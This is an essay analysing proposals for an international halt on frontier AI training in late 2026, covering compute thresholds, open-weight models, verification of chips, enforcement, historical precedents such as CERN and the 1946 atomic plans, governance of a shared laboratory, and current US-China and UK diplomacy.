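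Compute limits originally focused on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies now also get large improvements from further training. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training a model it had released three months earlier. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported particularly large gains in work that requires repeated coding, tool use and debugging. A limit could cover this by counting all the training behind a model, as Aguirre proposed. It would not cover the compute used to run the finished model, for example by letting it reason for longer or setting thousands of copies to work on one problem. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Scher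 and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement depends on training remaining the main route to more capable AI.

Compute is harder still to count when developers use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. For example, a student might take 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and its teacher 10^26. If only the student's own training counts, it is legal under MAGIC's limit. Aguirre would add the teacher's training compute, which brings the total to about 100 times the limit. His rule is sensible, but an inspector would have to know where the training text came from, and a developer could mix the teacher's answers with other material or lie about their origin.

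### Models that anyone can download

Companies that publish a model's weights let anyone with suitable computers run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight models and the best publicly available closed model by counting the days since the closed model had reached the same score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap with the best existing AI is probably larger.

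Open-weight models can already do damage. Epoch AI's researchers gave one, GLM 5.3, Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome.

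A treaty cannot recall published models that thousands of people have already copied. A ban could stop companies from training and publishing stronger ones. Attackers would then be limited to the old models while defenders repaired the weaknesses those models can find. A ban could also bar cloud companies from hosting the most dangerous published models. People could still train published models further and use them to train other models, if they could get the chips.

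Scher and colleagues' 16-chip rule for private hardware could make the largest models awkward to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes even at four bits each, while 16 H100s have only about 1.3 terabytes of memory. But the H200, a later version of the chip with the same computing speed, has more memory, and 16 of them could hold the model. A user who accepted slower speeds could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory. The rule would therefore hinder people who wanted to run thousands of copies much more than someone who needed one.

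If the ban had begun in early December 2026, the public would have kept models about as good as the best closed ones of three months earlier. Each month of delay adds stronger models that governments can't take back and more chips that they would have to find. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold.

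### How inspectors would check

Governments could check compliance with an agreement mainly by inspecting the chips they know about, to make sure they are used as claimed, and by searching for undeclared chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered both tasks, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. Its co-authors included Miles Brundage, who had proposed a joint civilian project the year before. The paper described six largely independent layers of verification, so that a government that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

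| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it has run. | Some features exist, but a skilled state could probably get round them. |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the data. |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors then check that the declared work explains it. | Needs sensors, software and computers that both sides trust. |
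| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations privately and safely. | Could start with little preparation. |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. | Could start with little preparation. |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal hidden work. | Already in use for other treaties. |

The layers that are ready now rely on people, so their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are to the government committing it. Someone is likely to object in a project that needs 5,000 engineers, but perhaps not in one that needs 50.

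Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in the whole system if engineers solve the technical problems and skilled attackers test the results. But they studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a training run at MAGIC's limit is smaller, needing 1,000 H100s for one month. Their conclusions are therefore more encouraging for a limit near 10^26 FLOP than for MAGIC's lower limit.

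Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, but that most other methods need years of development. They recommended tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, because chips come from a few factories and a covert project might use many ordinary-looking buildings.

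Future chips could report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. This method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret signing key, because they could then answer from a computer near the server while the chip was on another continent.

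Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing without learning a company's or a military's secrets. Data centres could keep a record of their work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. Such computers don't yet exist, and Scher and Thiergart say they would be difficult to build. Another approach is to fit each chip with a sealed security processor that compares the chip's memory with the declared task, and to enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

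The halt agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin with methods available now. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to every monitored chip. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using a combination of sales records, electricity use, tips from employees and short-notice inspections. The agreement would not rely on owners to come forward, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Under the 16-chip rule, inspectors could treat any larger unregistered cluster as a violation without having to show what it was for.

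Finding the existing chips would be difficult. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At Scher and colleagues' price, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, which could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about a month if they were all in one place. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and an inspection system would be stricter than export controls, which don't put cameras in foreign data centres. Still, these smugglers evaded a control that the United States was actively trying to enforce.

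### Koonin's objection

In June 2026 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former US energy official now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argued in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can't verify limits on AI development the way they verify limits on nuclear weapons. He compared AI with two earlier dangers by how easily outsiders can detect each.

Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect because they require uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants. Satellites can photograph the plants, and tests shake the ground and can release radioactive material. Inspectors can visit facilities and count materials, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded them for a time. Making a biological weapon requires only a good laboratory, but there can still be signs of it. A company that makes DNA to order may notice a dangerous sequence, and a country planning an attack might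 vaccinate its own people first.

Koonin placed AI among the technologies hardest to control. A data centre for training AI looks much like one for advertising or weather forecasting, and he wrote that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers is indistinguishable from running a weather forecast. The main methods are public, anyone can rent chips, and a finished model can be sent across a border in seconds.

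Koonin is right about finished models, as the open-weight ones show, and partly right about training. Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors would probably struggle to identify a chip's task from its power use alone if a government was trying to mislead them. But Koonin says little about what inspectors could learn with access to the building, the chips and the staff. Hausenloy and colleagues pointed out that the cloud company in Koonin's example already knows who rented the computers and for how long.

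Koonin's argument is strong against a low, permanent limit but much weaker against a temporary limit on the largest runs. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. His 70-billion-parameter model would therefore reach 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model of that size. That puts his example close to MAGIC's limit, where hiding a run is easiest. He also wrote that a bedroom or a bunker could serve as an AI laboratory. That may be true for a small model, but a bedroom could not hold 100,000 H100s and the power supply for a small city.

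Koonin's argument would gradually become stronger as better algorithms shrank the training runs that inspectors need to find. He recommended narrower agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He also wanted public money for research into how models work internally, because it might later make verification easier. The narrower agreements would address some of the worst uses of AI, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence outside the Island.

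### Catching a violator and stopping one

Detecting a violation doesn't end it. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Years of negotiations and sanctions followed, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Governments would have much less time to respond to a violation involving AI. A country with 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Everyone would know, but economic sanctions would barely have taken effect by then. Scher and colleagues distinguish open violations from secret ones and admit that their detection methods would not prevent an open one. They considered a stricter plan in which governments dismantle the chips and chip factories, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected it because they wanted people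 to keep the benefits of existing AI.

The proposed agreement relies on diplomacy and sanctions, followed if necessary by other means of disrupting the project. It doesn't specify those means, but they could include a cyberattack like Stuxnet or an air strike. Governments would have to decide whether to take such risks on incomplete evidence. For example, a whistleblower might report a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips that satellites can't confirm, and the accused government might have an innocent explanation but refuse to prove it for military reasons.

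Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would make enforcement faster. Aguirre suggested that each licence could cover a small amount of computing and require approval from several authorities. If the authorities withheld approval, the chips would stop working without anyone sending aircraft. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any shutdown, since a government that could switch off its rivals' computers might do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

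Aguirre believed existing chips had the hardware for a first version of this system. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about chips already in use, because an owner who intends to cheat can refuse to install the necessary software. Until chips with secure licences have replaced most of the old ones, the other members would have to be willing to act within weeks, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons.

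## Whether rival states would join, and who would govern

Nobody could safely force the United States or China to obey a ban on advanced AI, so both would have to join willingly. They would also have to agree on who would run the one laboratory exempt from the ban. European governments have successfully shared a laboratory at CERN since the 1950s. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to put atomic weapons research under international control.

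### What CERN shows

Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. Each member state has two delegates on the council but only one vote. In a 2024 essay for the London think tank Chatham House, Elliot Jones explained that one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientific interests. A simple majority settles most questions, but the council needs two-thirds of all members to appoint a director-general and unanimity to admit a new state. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, though it has the same vote as Bulgaria.

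Jones thought these rules kept any single state from abusing its position. They also let CERN's council act against a country. In March 2022 it suspended Russia's observer status over the invasion of Ukraine. An AI facility could not do this so easily. CERN's physicists could carry on without Russia, but if the Island expelled China, China would probably start training its own models again.

Under its convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available, so a government that distrusts its neighbours can read what their scientists have found. But the Island would have to keep its most important results secret, and those results would have military value whatever the scientists intended.

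CERN has no legal monopoly, and for decades it competed with Fermilab, an American laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues compared MAGIC with CERN and with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, because both control machines that scientists cannot use anywhere else. They wrote that ITER is too expensive and complex for any single country to copy. But several private companies can already afford to train advanced AI, so expense wouldn't protect the Island's monopoly.

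CERN's founders also did not have to take a profitable business away from anyone, whereas large companies are extremely interested in superintelligence. Defending his own idea of a CERN for AI in 2023, Marcus wrote that he had meant it for problems too complex for individual laboratories and not lucrative enough to interest the large companies.

CERN is good evidence that friendly governments can jointly fund a laboratory and run it well, but it is much weaker evidence about rivals. The Soviet Union did not join, and in 1956 it founded a separate institute with its allies at Dubna, near Moscow. Neither the United States nor China is a member today.

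### The atomic plans of 1946

The closest precedent for the Island is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan that the US government published in March 1946. It is named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who led the panel of consultants that drafted it. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member.

The proposed international Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Only the authority would have been allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could have kept safer activities, such as producing radioactive materials for hospitals.

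The panel considered leaving the dangerous plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but rejected this for two reasons. Inspectors would have to keep judging whether a plant was for electricity or for bombs. If only the authority could own such plants, any national one would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, and the panel doubted that talented scientists would stay in a job policing others. The authority's staff would keep up to date by running the plants and doing the research themselves.

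This second reason is a good argument for giving an AI inspectorate its own laboratory, but it doesn't show that the laboratory has to build superintelligence.

The report relied on spreading the authority's plants among countries, rather than on a plan for punishing violators. A government that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a decisive advantage, and the others would have time to respond. This approach would not work well for AI, because a country that seized one of ten copies of a model would have the whole model, whereas seizing one of ten uranium plants would yield only about a tenth of the material.

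President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added to it the requirements that violators face swift and certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to escape it by veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, then work out controls. It also refused to give up its veto.

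Both governments had understandable fears. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have let in foreign inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Countries friendly to the United States would probably have had a majority on the authority. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

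The veto is only part of the explanation. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies were supplying the design. Historians disagree about whether a gentler American offer could have succeeded, but a different voting rule would probably not have persuaded Stalin to stop.

The order of steps would be easier to settle for a ban on AI training than it was for atomic weapons in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. The United States and China both have advanced AI and could halt their largest training runs on the same day. A shared laboratory would be harder, because if American companies gave it their best methods and the agreement collapsed a year later, Chinese scientists would keep what they had learned. MAGIC's plan to start with models at the level of GPT-4 would reduce this risk, because both countries passed that level long ago and neither would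 have to contribute anything secret at first.

### What the United States and China would risk

In April 2023 Hogarth judged that China was unlikely to race ahead. American export controls were keeping the best chips from Chinese companies, and he doubted that the Communist Party would let a company build something more powerful than the country's leaders.

The prediction that China would not take the lead in AI has held so far. But China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed model, even though China has far less computing power than the United States.

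The United States should have less to lose from an agreement if its lead is three months rather than three years. But politicians may conclude that with so small a lead, they can't risk slowing down at all. Chinese leaders might suspect that a ban on large training runs was meant to keep China permanently in second place.

A government's temptation to cheat depends partly on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government values a lasting joint halt at 10 points. Secretly building superintelligence first would be worth 15 points if it went well and nothing if it ended in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, cheating is worth 15 × (1 − *p*) on average. When *p* is above one in three, this is less than 10, so the government will keep its promise even if nobody is checking.

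At a 10% risk, cheating is worth 13.5 points, so the government will comply only if it fears getting caught. If discovery would restart an open race worth 5 points, inspections will deter it when they have more than about a 41% chance of finding the project. For a government that saw no danger, that chance would have to be above 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fear of the technology can partly make up for weak inspections. One worried government still isn't enough, since the less worried one has more reason to cheat.

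In September 2026, President Trump did not sound very worried. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Smaller states and the companies

Most countries have no chance of building superintelligence first, so they would give up little by joining. Hausenloy and colleagues expected developing countries to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI, and pointed out that these countries have little power over the companies that make it.

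The MAGIC proposal cites the TRIPS agreement, a set of World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property, as a precedent for sharing MAGIC's benefits, and credits it with helping poorer countries obtain medicines. This is a strange example because TRIPS required most members to grant patents on medicines, which often made the medicines more expensive. In 2001, during the AIDS epidemic, developing countries had to press for a declaration confirming that they could override those patents. Their experience is a reason for any country considering MAGIC to get its share of the benefits in writing before it signs.

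A few smaller countries could demand a lot in return for joining. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, so controls on chips would not work without both countries. Others would lose by joining, such as the United Arab Emirates, which has invested heavily in AI data centres.

The companies would lose the most. In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, roughly ten times what CERN spends in a year. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to grow a great deal to pay for them.

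Under a ban like MAGIC's, companies could presumably keep selling their existing models, so this revenue would not end immediately. But without better models to sell, Anthropic would probably struggle to meet its commitments, and the losses would spread to chip suppliers, data-centre owners and lenders. Governments that turned the companies into something like CERN, as Hogarth wanted, would now have to take over these contracts, cancel them or let the companies fail.

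Some company leaders were once open to the idea. In May 2023, when OpenAI had far less to lose, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join.

### Who would be in charge

The MAGIC proposal does not specify how members would vote, who would appoint the director or who could order a halt. Possible models include CERN's council and the UN Security Council, which *A Narrow Path* uses as the model for its executive board. Each would cause different problems at a superintelligence facility.

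| Decision | One vote per state, as at CERN | Vetoes for the major powers |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the director | Small states could outvote the United States and China together. | Rivals might agree only on a weak candidate. |
| Ordering a halt | The members might take too long to assemble a majority. | One power could keep a dangerous project running. |
| Letting work continue | A majority could ignore a major power's warning. | One power could stop everything, for good or bad reasons. |
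| Using the strongest model | A majority could vote to give itself access. | One power could deny access to everyone else. |

Votes could instead depend on what each member contributes, as they largely do at the International Monetary Fund. But if votes followed shares of computing power, the United States would win every simple-majority vote, and China would have no reason to join.

A veto is useful for safety if it lets a member stop the research, but dangerous if it lets a member block a halt. The treaty could therefore let any major member order a temporary halt and require broad agreement to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for a US project work similarly.

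Giving every member a veto would often halt the work. If five members each objected to 10% of proposed steps, independently of one another, they would block about 41% of them. Some objections would be about safety and others about trade or Taiwan. A member that got tired of waiting might leave and restart its own programme.

Rules on using the strongest model would matter as much as rules on building it. A government that could question it in private might get a military plan or a way into a rival's computers. The treaty could forbid private use and give every member a record of all questions and answers. That would be a reasonable start, but scientists working with the model every day would still learn things their own governments wanted to know.

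Cryptography could make it harder for a few members to take the model. A facility with five members could encrypt the weights and give each member one share of the key, so that any four shares unlock the weights and three reveal nothing. Three members could not then take the model, and one member could not keep it locked, although two could. In general, if *k* of *n* shares unlock the weights, any *k* members can take the model and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block its use. Raising *k* protects the model better against a majority but lets a smaller group block its use.

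Splitting the key protects only stored weights. Chips normally need unencrypted weights to run a model, so soldiers who entered while the model was running might be able to copy it. Staff could cut the power if they had time and were willing to disobey the soldiers. Chips that needed regular licences from several members would also stop working for the host, but the host could try to run a stolen copy on other chips.

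Under CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France, the authorities of both countries need permission to enter its site. The same legal protection might keep a host country's police out of the Island, but it would not stop an army from entering.

### One owner or one winner

If the facility succeeded, whoever controlled it might become more powerful than any government, and nobody outside would have comparable AI to resist with. Vetoes would protect the United States and China from each other, but would not stop the two from agreeing to share control and dominate everyone else.

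Supporters of a monopoly reply that competition could also end in one. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, the first company to reach superintelligence may pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. That company would be run by people whom no public body had chosen, whereas an international facility would at least have published rules, outside auditors and several suspicious governments watching one another.

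This reply is convincing only if one developer would pull far ahead of the others. By December 2026 none had. Several companies were close behind the leader, and customers who disliked one could use another. While that lasts, competition limits each company's power. It might not last long, because AI is quickly taking over research at the leading companies.

The facility might also be less accountable than its supporters suggest. Council delegates would answer to their governments, and not all of those governments answer to voters. If China had a veto on the council, the Chinese Communist Party would share in oversight that Hogarth wanted to be democratic. Secrecy would make it hard even for voters in democracies to judge what their delegates had agreed to. A ban without a laboratory would avoid this problem while it held, because no one would have a superintelligent system to control.

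### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government publicly backs an exclusive international facility. In 2026 the United States and China began regular talks on AI, but the talks are about much smaller steps.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese government's version of the announcement calls it an AI dialogue. Mills reported that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI and that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

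Before the next meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would involve the US and Chinese governments sharing methods for testing AI models and warning each other about serious incidents while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also discussed superintelligence, without defining it. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne,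 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These contacts could save lives if an AI system caused an accident that one country mistook for an attack. They might also lead to a larger arrangement, since inspectors would need agreed testing methods. But a hotline requires very little trust. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the controls would test an already fragile truce.

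American policy at home has moved further. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, described how the Trump administration, which had favoured rapid deployment, began to consider reviewing models before release that May. By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

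- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a moratorium. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. None of the bills is law, and none would move the work to a shared laboratory. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that a separate proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence was making no progress in September.

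Britain has made the most ambitious diplomatic offer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its G20 presidency to produce an agreement he calls the "Manchester Compact", based on his four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His government will seek the agreement before introducing a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

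The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would probably be a list of shared promises. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a Chatham House article, argues that Britain could use the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but would need the support of the United States and China. Britain can draft the text and offer its testing experts, but it has little to give either country in exchange for slowing down.

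A disaster might change what governments are willing to sign. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026) considered how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommended preparing for one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The events of 1946 support him, because governments had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and still could not agree. An AI disaster that hurt both the United States and China might be more persuasive, since the atomic bombings left one of the two negotiating powers with a weapon the other badly wanted.
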